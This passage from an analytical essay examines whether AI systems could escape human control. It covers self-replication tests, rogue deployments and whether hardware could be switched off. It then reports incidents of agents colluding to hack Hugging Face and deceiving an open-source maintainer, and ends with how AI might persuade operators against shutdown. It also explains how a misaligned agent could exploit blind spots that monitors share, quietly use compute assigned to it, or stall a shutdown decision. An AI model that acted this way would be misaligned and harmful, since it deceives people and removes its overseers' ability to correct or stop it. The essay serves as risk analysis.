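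Karnofsky's estimate is about 11,000 times what the example with 15 trillion tokens would allow. The computing in that example could run one copy for about 28,500 years. His figures are assumptions about a system that might arrive around 2036, and nobody has trained a model on anything like that scale. By the same rules of thumb, a model running at 50 tokens per second would need about 170 quadrillion tokens of training data to produce his ratio.

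Karnofsky's argument does not require the first generation of copies to be that large, though. He expects the copies to earn money to pay for more hardware, and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have. Growing from 104,000 copies to 300 million would take between eleven and twelve doublings. How long that takes would depend largely on the supply of chips and electricity, because software can be copied quickly but a chip factory takes years to build.

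Some people object that if many companies and governments have AI, they will balance one another. Karnofsky replies that the danger depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. This follows only if the systems side with one another against people, which he states as a starting assumption. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems depend on our computers and power stations, while people on another planet would have their own.

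Karnofsky gives a good reason to think that a group of AI systems could be dangerous even if none of them is superintelligent. He does not show how likely the systems are to share a goal, and his argument is convincing only if they could keep the hardware they run on.

### Evidence on self-replication

Companies copy AI models every day, so there could be a great many copies of one AI system even if it never copied itself. But copies that the system made on hardware outside its developer's control would be much harder to recall. Researchers call an AI system's copying of itself self-replication or autonomous replication, and several groups have tested for it.

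The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of 20 tests called RepliBench to measure how well AI models can replicate themselves. The tests cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy, and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

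The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start a copy and keep it running. In the real world, a system would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. A system with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI used simplified versions of the real tasks. It thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

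A low success rate may be less reassuring when there are many copies. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 94% chance of at least one success. But attempts by identical copies are not really independent, because a skill that one copy lacks, they all lack. Each failure also gives people another chance to notice.

More recent models do much better on at least one demanding test. In May 2026, Palisade Research published an experiment in which AI agents had to break into other computers and start a working copy of a model there. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. In some trials, the new copy then carried out the next attack.

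The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them the tools to do it and deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, so these figures do not mean that a leading model could escape from its developer four times out of five. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains, the commercial models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they copied Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. A misaligned agent that did this outside a test would leave behind a different and probably weaker AI system, which might not share its goals. To copy itself, the agent would have to steal its own weights, which developers can guard much more closely than the owner of a badly maintained website guards a server.

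*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) gives the evidence on autonomous replication its lowest rating, "speculative". It found two studies, one with evidence for the capability and one with evidence against it. But the paper considered only systems available up to mid-2025, so its rating does not cover the later models that Palisade tested. It also notes that researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities without acting irresponsibly. For example, letting an AI system try to spread across the internet would be the most convincing test of whether it could.

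METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came closer to real conditions by studying the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected the robustness that agents could achieve to increase substantially in the following months. This was not a fully independent audit, because any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use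 of its private information.

A high rate of replication would not by itself mean that people were about to lose control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disagreement among its experts about which combination of abilities would be enough for that to happen. Escaped copies that could do nothing except survive would be a nuisance, like the computer worms people already live with.

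### Whether people could switch the hardware off

Each copy of a large model needs far more hardware than a computer virus does. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight, which is too much for a single AI chip's memory. It therefore has to run on several chips, usually in a data centre that someone owns and that uses a lot of electricity. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, told Live Science that the most powerful models needed too many resources to feasibly replicate themselves yet. Other experts said that moving such large files across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

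Karnofsky accepts that if people realised what was happening, they could hamper the AI systems by attacking or shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. But he thinks a large population of AI systems would find some way to secure a modest amount of hardware, and that this could be enough for them to build up their strength. They might steal computing power, rent it or misuse what people had assigned to them.

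Stolen computing power is the easiest to take back once someone notices. METR (2026) reported that an outside attacker had used credentials stolen from METR to run AI models for three weeks. Although METR studies rogue AI, it did not notice sooner. But stolen credentials stop working as soon as the provider cancels them, and the attacker never had the models' weights. An AI system that ran on stolen hardware would have to keep finding more as owners fixed their security.

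Renting is more stable, because a provider has no reason to cut off a customer who pays. Karnofsky notes that people can rent servers without appearing in person, so an AI system might impersonate a customer or recruit a human to sign the contract. Passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power were among the tasks on which AISI's models did best. Still, the copies would have to earn their rent while competing with legal businesses that use similar AI systems. Governments could also require stricter checks on large customers, though these would not catch a real person who rented servers for an AI system.

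Governments would first have to know where the hardware is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracking shipments of AI chips through manufacturers and distributors. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that chips work only with valid authorisation. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), existing versions of this technology are not yet secure enough against determined attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to coordinate to put it into all the most advanced chips. If countries did this, escaped copies would probably be limited to older hardware while everyone else's improved.

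None of this would do much to stop AI systems from misusing computing power assigned to them. These systems do not need to break into servers or rent them, because a company is already running them on its own. If one in a hundred of the 104,000 copies in the example secretly spent a tenth of its time on something else, the unauthorised work would match the output of about 100 copies working full time. It would all happen on authorised chips at an address the government knew. Karnofsky imagines a more extreme case in which a company's AI systems fake their results well enough to use most of its servers for their own ends. METR's finding about small rogue deployments suggests that a modest version was already plausible in early 2026.

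A company can still shut down every server it owns, even if, as Axios points out, there may be no single plug to pull. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, both members of the US Congress, have introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The bill would help most with copies on the companies' own hardware, and least with copies on hardware that someone else had rented or that an AI system had stolen.

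The hardware objection is strong for escaped copies, at least for now, because they would start with few chips and would have to hide from everyone who had more. It is weaker for copies that companies run on purpose, because managers would have to notice that something was wrong and then decide that stopping it was worth losing all the copies' legitimate work. That loss grows as more people come to depend on the copies. Companies might use other AI systems to find the misbehaving copies and leave the rest running, but this would work only if those systems did not side with the misbehaving copies.

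## Whether AI systems would act together or check one another

If no single AI system has a decisive strategic advantage, AI systems threaten human control only if they act together, or if their rivalry pushes people aside. This could happen in three ways:

- Several systems have a common goal. They may be copies of one model, and they can work towards the goal without striking any bargain.
- Systems with different goals bargain, because each expects to get more of what it wants by cooperating.
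- Rival systems never cooperate, but the competition between them leaves people with less and less influence.

Copies of one model do not automatically have a common goal. Two copies that each aim to win the same chess tournament are opponents, even though their weights are identical. They would have a common goal if both aimed, for example, to keep their model in use, because it wouldn't matter which copy achieved this.

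### The case for mutual checks

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, does not share their fears. He has argued in interviews and public posts that if someone builds a dangerous AI system, larger and better-funded groups of well-meaning people will build better systems to stop it, much as societies use police against criminals. Bengio's 2024 blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* discusses a version of this argument that some people use to defend the free release of powerful models. They say that if everyone had such a system, the good ones would win because there are more good people than bad.

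Some readers of Bengio's earlier post on rogue AI raised a related objection. They argued that by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue system, people will probably have other systems that are nearly as capable. The rogue system would have to defeat people aided by those systems, which would be much harder than defeating humanity as it was in 2023.

The defending systems would not have to be perfectly aligned. A bank's fraud detector with slightly wrong goals would still catch thieves, as long as it had no reason to help them.

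In his 2023 *FAQ*, Bengio accepts that AI could help people detect new diseases, secure computers and track fraud. But he thinks AI systems used for defense would probably have to be safe and aligned, which their owners' good intentions could not guarantee.

Bengio argues that even if most AI systems were good, they might lose to a rogue minority. The outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and the attackers can choose a weapon that favours them. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once, before the defenders had a cure. If infections doubled every three days and a cure took 90 days, one infection would become about a billion in that time, however many AI systems were working on the cure. In a real epidemic, though, people would slow the spread by isolating themselves. Human attackers seldom use such weapons,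 partly because the disease could come back to kill them, a risk that an AI system would not face.

AI systems need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so a system that wanted to survive would be foolish to kill them. Bengio's example best fits a system that could run everything with robots, a possibility he raises elsewhere in the post, or one that did not care about surviving. The example also involves mass death, and a system that wanted to control people rather than kill them would need other means.

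Attackers have less of an advantage in computer security than in biology, so LeCun's argument is stronger here. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it, and they can restore a damaged system from a backup. However, Bengio notes in the *FAQ* that today's defences are designed for single, carefully made attacks, not for many different attacks at once.

### What happened at Hugging Face

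The argument for mutual checks also depends on AI systems opposing one another's misconduct. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides unusually detailed evidence on whether they would. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Most of the figures below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

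OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages for others in a software service they all used.

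Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale.

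About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but this overstates how many held back, because some had stopped running before the attack began. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand are a better guide. Over 90% of them joined, so at most 53 did not. We can learn little from the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, because METR's data do not cover them and many probably did not know the board existed.

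The agents rarely checked one another. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. A third agent, which had probably joined the attack, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

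This is evidence against the hope that AI agents will spontaneously report one another. But nobody had asked these agents to watch for misconduct, and nearly all were copies of one model. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is better evidence of what happens without checks than of how well checks work.

### What the agents wanted

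METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about, or gain access to, the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
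| Explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

These agents did not need a deep common goal to work together. Each was trying to pass its own test, and one general method of cheating would have worked for all of them.

The agents did not need the notes, because soon after the board began they had worked out answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. But they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of agents accepted this belief and attacked a company because of it.

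Some agents did risk their own chance of passing to help others, by running experiments that might provide information for the rest. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Often, though, the volunteers were close to the end of their computing budget or thought they had already spoiled their own results, so they gave up little. Another agent planned an experiment for the group's benefit but cancelled it when it judged the risk to its own task too high.

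Training may explain much of the cooperation, without any plan against people. OpenAI reports that it trained agents of the research model while an earlier, unintended message board was available, so they may have learned that such boards were useful. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases.

The incident does not show whether the agents shared any long-term goals. It lasted days, and almost everything the agents wrote concerned the test. When the main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, activity fell sharply. However, METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so we cannot rule that out.

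The group's habits outlasted some of its members. Agents that were about to stop running passed their notes to successors. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had invented. A group of AI agents could therefore pursue an aim for longer than any one of them ran, but only if new agents kept adopting it.

### Monitors with the same flaw

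Developers can assign AI systems to monitor other AI systems, rather than rely on agents to report one another spontaneously. They can also use several monitors in case one fails, though this works much better if the monitors fail independently.

Suppose three monitors check an agent's work, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three miss the same action is

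0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose a harmful action has a 5% chance of falling into a blind spot that all three monitors share. At least 5% of harmful actions would then get past all three, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected if the monitors failed independently. A fourth independent monitor would reduce that 0.1% to 0.01%, but if all four shared the blind spot, the failure rate would stay above 5%.

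Even 5% may be too optimistic, because it assumes that harmful actions fall into the blind spot by chance. A misaligned agent that discovered the blind spot could choose only actions that fell into it, and the monitors would miss all of them. Copies of the agent could do the same if they could communicate or find the blind spot themselves.

Monitors can share a flaw without conspiring, because they may have learned from the same data or been rewarded in similar ways. METR encountered something like this in its investigation. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The analysing agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysis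 did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysing agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

METR found no specific case in which an analysing agent lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A monitor might side with an agent deliberately or merely judge things the same way. The difference may not matter much to a developer, since either failure lets the agent continue, but the two failures call for different remedies. Monitors from several companies, trained on different data, would probably share fewer flaws, though they could still make a deal with the agent they were supposed to watch.

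Some checks do not depend on an AI system's judgement. A bank can refuse any payment above a fixed limit, however persuasive the agent's explanation. Such rules are crude, and an agent might split one large payment into many small ones, but a flaw in a language model does not make them fail.

### Bargains between different systems

To act together, AI systems with different goals have to find one another, agree on terms and trust that the others will keep to them. Bengio argues that negotiated deals work only when neither side can defeat the other with high enough certainty. This is why, he says, people could not count on a deal with a superintelligent system. By the same reasoning, bargaining would probably be easiest among AI systems of similar strength, as in a world without a dominant system.

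Economists have tested whether AI agents with opposed interests would cooperate at the expense of others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. For a product that cost $1 to make, ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, while a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and with one wording of the instructions they came close to the monopoly price.

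In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs described a simulation in which agents ran competing vending machines for a year and could email one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing arrangement. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

In both experiments the agents cooperated because it was profitable, and the researchers had told them to seek profit. The experiments show that rival AI systems won't necessarily check one another, but they leave open whether different systems would discover a common interest in escaping human control, or keep a bargain for years when one of them could gain by breaking it. In a pricing game, an agent that undercuts its partner can expect retaliation in the next round. But if an agent revealed a conspiracy against humans, they might shut down all the other conspirators,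 leaving none to retaliate.

The agents at Hugging Face seldom bargained. METR found only a few explicit trades, such as one in which two agents each agreed to maintain a file that both needed. Most agents gave information away without asking for anything in return. They had trouble with trust, however, because agents impersonated others by accident, overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. On 13 July some began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. At least 19 agents did so that day, although at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

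A developer might use this distrust by promising that any system that exposed a conspiracy would keep running, while the other conspirators would be shut down. The offer would appeal most to a system whose goals differed from the others'. It would do little to divide copies that all wanted the same outcome and did not mind which of them survived. It would also work only while people still had the power to keep the promise, so it would fail if the AI systems gained a collective advantage.

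### Rivals that never cooperate

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between AI systems could harm people even if the systems don't conspire. Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others, even outside biology. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on those that did well, and drop those that customers don't want.

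Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to favour AI systems that help them win. Some of the traits that help would be bad for people, such as deceiving others, acquiring power or acting without human approval. Competition could favour these traits even if nobody wants them for their own sake.

Suppose 1% of the AI systems that freight companies use act without waiting for a manager's approval. They are faster, so every three months their number grows by 20% relative to the others. After six and a half years they are in the majority, though no system has persuaded, attacked or made a deal with any other.

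Checks between AI systems would do little to stop companies from removing human oversight. A freight company's AI system has a reason to expose a competitor that bribes port officials, because the bribes take business from its own company. It has no such reason to complain that a competitor has stopped asking managers for approval, especially if its own company plans to do the same.

One weakness of Hendrycks's comparison with natural selection is that people choose which AI systems to build and buy. The process is therefore more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders have made dogs more obedient than wolves. If customers or regulators rejected systems that acted without approval, selection would favour systems that waited for it. Hendrycks recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

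Dog breeders can see whether a dog bites, but customers may not be able to tell a safe AI system from one that behaves well only during testing. If the deceptive system is also cheaper to run, it will spread even under rules meant to stop it.

Rival AI systems would at least not unite to defend their position. If companies and countries could agree to change the rules of the competition, systems that had spread under the old rules would lose their advantage. Recovery would be much harder if the systems shared a goal, because they could resist the new rules together.

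## Manipulation and persuasion of people

A misaligned AI system that could persuade people to leave it on would not have to steal hardware or strike deals with other systems. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reported Hinton's prediction that AI systems would manipulate people so that nobody switched them off. In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Hinton warned that superintelligent systems might also manipulate people to gain more power, according to Oxford Alumni's *We Might Be Doomed, But It’s Not a New Idea*.

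A system that can only talk has power only through people who do what it suggests, so the danger depends on how persuasive it is.

### Hinton's argument about the red button

Hinton explained his reasoning in July 2025, when a podcast host asked him why people couldn't just turn AI off at the wall. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called this "the obvious sensible question" and answered roughly as follows:

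1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. It will then be much more persuasive than people. (In July 2025 he thought it was already about as persuasive as a person.)
3. Somebody has to be in charge of the "big red button" that turns AI off, and the AI will be able to talk to them.
4. It will tell them that terrible things will happen if they press the button, and it will convince them.

He added that the AI might also interfere with the button's machinery, but for that it would need more than words.

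According to Storyboard18, Hinton thinks AI systems have picked up people's manipulative techniques just by learning to predict the next word in huge amounts of online text. They would also have a motive to manipulate people, because a system with almost any goal can work out that it won't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. His favourite example is a test in which a model learned from an engineer's emails that he was having an affair and was about to replace it, then planned to blackmail him. That was a threat rather than persuasion, and it would work only on an engineer with a secret.

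In a lecture in Shanghai, Hinton compared people facing superintelligent AI to three-year-olds facing adults, who can manipulate them very easily (Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). But adults also control small children physically. A parent who cannot persuade a three-year-old to leave the playground can pick the child up, which a system that can only talk cannot do.

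Hinton also compares AI to Donald Trump, who, he says, managed to invade the US Capitol without going there, just by talking to people. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, a critical essay, notes that this argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, although Hinton also argues for AI consciousness. The example shows that words can set off violence at a distance. But Trump was president and had held the public's attention for years, and the crowd delayed Congress by only a few hours.

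The weak point in the argument is the inference that an AI system much more persuasive than people could persuade the person at the button. Even the best barrister in the country loses cases when the evidence is bad enough. To judge whether the inference holds, we need to know what kind of influence an AI system would use, how much would be enough, and how much AI systems have now.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and attachment

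Suppose a hospital manager must decide tonight whether to switch off an AI system that schedules operations, because her engineers think it has a dangerous fault. The system could influence her in several ways:

- Persuasion gives her reasons that she can examine. The system tells her, truthfully, that a shutdown would postpone 200 operations.
- Deception gives her a false belief. The system says 200 when its own forecast is 12.
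- Manipulation gets around her judgement, even if everything the system says is true. It waits until she is exhausted and then brings up a patient who died after the last shutdown.
- Emotional attachment makes her want to keep the system for its own sake. She has confided in it every evening since her divorce, and she would miss it.

A colleague with access to the hospital's records could expose the false figure. A rule against making such decisions alone or late at night would help against manipulation. Neither would do much about attachment, which the system may never have tried to create. Truthful persuasion may not need a remedy, because the manager might be right to leave the system on. Hinton's argument describes a loss of control only if people keep AI running when they have good reason to stop it.

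### How much persuasion would be enough

AI systems could escape control by swaying a few key decision-makers, by dividing the public so that it cannot act, or by gaining human defenders.

How hard it would be to sway the decision-makers depends on who has to agree. Suppose five officials are in charge of the button, and an AI system has a 30% chance of talking any one of them out of pressing it. If each official can press it alone, the system has to convince all five, and its chance of doing so is

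0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2%.

If the button works only when all five agree, the system has to convince just one of them, and its chance is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 83%.

Both figures assume independent decisions. The first would be higher if all five officials heard the same clever argument.

A system could divide the public with only a small effect on each person, provided it reached a great many people. If 52% of voters in a referendum wanted to shut down certain AI systems and 48% did not, changing the minds of just over one in 26 supporters would reverse the result. An even split might also be enough to prevent a shutdown, because politicians often put off decisions when the electorate is evenly divided, and a delay would leave the systems running.

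A few hundred defenders might be enough to protect an AI from a shutdown if they included an engineer willing to copy the model's weights beforehand, a lawyer who could delay the shutdown in court, and someone with spare servers. They would need to be strongly committed, because they might have to risk their jobs or go to prison. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK, Hinton questioned whether increasingly intelligent machines might eventually deserve rights. Anyone who decided that they did would have a moral reason to oppose a shutdown, even if no AI system had tried to recruit them.

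### How well AI persuades strangers

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from a group led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and AISI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised average agreement by almost 12 points.

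The models were most persuasive when instructed to offer a lot of facts and evidence. This shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average. So the manipulative skills that worry Hinton were not what moved people, at least in short conversations about policy. However, the models had at most a participant's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and nine personal details. A chatbot that had read two years of someone's private messages would have much more information to use.

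An AI system well behind the most capable ones could still be good at persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model whose weights anyone can download and had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

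The 2025 experiments compared AI systems only with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled people, who competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The 6,923 participants were randomly assigned to text conversations with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

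| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. Their row uses only the AI results from their own experiment, while the other rows use an average across three experiments. The debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points, measured in the same way as the last row.

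Much of the AI systems' lead came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI systems led because they made more arguments in the time available, not because they understood people better. An official might remove most of this advantage by limiting the argument to one page and taking a day to think about it.

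These results support Hinton's expectation that AI would become more persuasive than people, at least in text and against strangers. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The results do not show that anyone became unable to resist. More than half of the initial opponents who talked to an AI still did not support the position, and they were taking part in a survey with little at stake, not guarding a button against a system they had reason to distrust. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade people, so the study did not test whether it would try to do so for its own ends.

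An effect this large could still decide the imaginary referendum. If an AI system converted 48% of the shutdown's supporters it talked to just before the vote, it would need to talk to about one supporter in twelve to change the result. In a country with 30 million voters, that is about 1.25 million conversations. Conversations in these experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so the 104,000 copies that could run on the hardware in the earlier example would finish in under three hours.

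Getting 1.25 million people to talk to a chatbot would be much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people outside a paid survey will discuss policy with one for 15 minutes, and that messaging platforms can require users to prove who they are. Some participants would also have changed their answers without any persuasion, so the 48% overstates the AI's effect.

### Attachment to chatbots

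In a 2025 study, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with it tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence on it. The researchers could not tell whether heavier use caused these feelings, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

Users' attachment to an AI model has already delayed its withdrawal. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, some describing the loss of a friend or partner, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that is probably several hundred thousand people.

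The protests show that AI can gain human defenders without asking for them. Those defenders had limited power, since they only delayed a commercial decision by about six months. OpenAI had little reason to insist on retiring the model in August 2025, when keeping it running for paying customers took some hardware but brought in subscriptions. A government that thought a model was dangerous would have a much stronger reason to ignore complaints. The protesters were also defending one model, and many might have been content to see a rival company's model shut down.

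Attachment would be more dangerous in someone with access to a model's weights than in a customer. A few hundred thousand angry customers cannot stop a company from switching off its own servers, but one engineer who believed the model was her friend might copy its weights before the shutdown. We cannot infer from the ChatGPT trial or the GPT-4o protests how often attachment becomes that strong.

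### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive and pressure a real person in pursuit of a goal, although nobody had told it to. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and AISI was testing it on a difficult hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes how the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

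The agent researched a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented online identities to press one of them to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In a related attempt, the agent sent people files and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run the code inside. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

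AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or whether it sometimes thought they were part of the test.

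This is still better evidence about motive than the persuasion experiments provide, because the agent itself came up with the deception as a means to its goal. It is also mildly reassuring about skill, since the agent had several false identities and plenty of patience but could not get one careful stranger to approve a change. AISI warns that several cases came close to success and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier. At a conference that week, Hinton said of AI-powered cyberattacks that an attacker "only needs to be successful once", while a defender has to succeed every time (Egan).

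The maintainer could keep the code out by doing nothing, but Hinton's operators would have to act to switch an AI system off. A system trying to stay on would need to keep them from acting, which is usually easier than persuading them to make a rash decision. Doubts, delays and requests for one more report would all help it. People could reverse this by building systems that switch off at a set time unless several officials agree to renew them. The AI would then have to persuade people to act, as the agent in AISI's test did.

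### Effects that fade

The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, as many psychologists would expect. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, participants kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants from the later experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

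The fading of a persuasive effect matters little when people make a decision only once, because a voter who changes her mind a month after a referendum cannot take back her vote. It matters more when an AI system persuades an official not to shut it down, because he can still do so days later. The system would have to keep persuading him, or persuade him again each time he reconsidered.

Chatbots are well suited to this. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, notes that AI systems do not tire of a conversation and can contact people as often as it takes to persuade them. A simple model shows how repeated conversations might add up. Suppose each one shifts a person's opinion by *d* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next. After many conversations, the shift just after each one settles at

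*d* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *d* is 10 points and 40% survives from one month to the next, monthly conversations produce a shift of about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, *r* is about 0.81 and the shift is about 52 points. The weekly figure is hard to believe, since a person who has heard the case thirty times is unlikely to move another ten points on hearing it again. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect of further conversations shrinks, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

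### Persuaders on the other side

If one AI system can make people more inclined to leave AI on, another can presumably reverse that effect. This objection is strong in ordinary politics, where rival parties can all use the same technology.

Counter-persuasion works less well when both sides rely on the same AI supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. Their concern is that companies could tilt public debate, but a misaligned model could do the same for its own ends. If asked to write the case for its own shutdown, it might produce something dull and slightly unconvincing, which would be hard to detect. Human campaigners could write the case themselves, but in the experiments they were as persuasive as AI only when the AI was limited to their speed.

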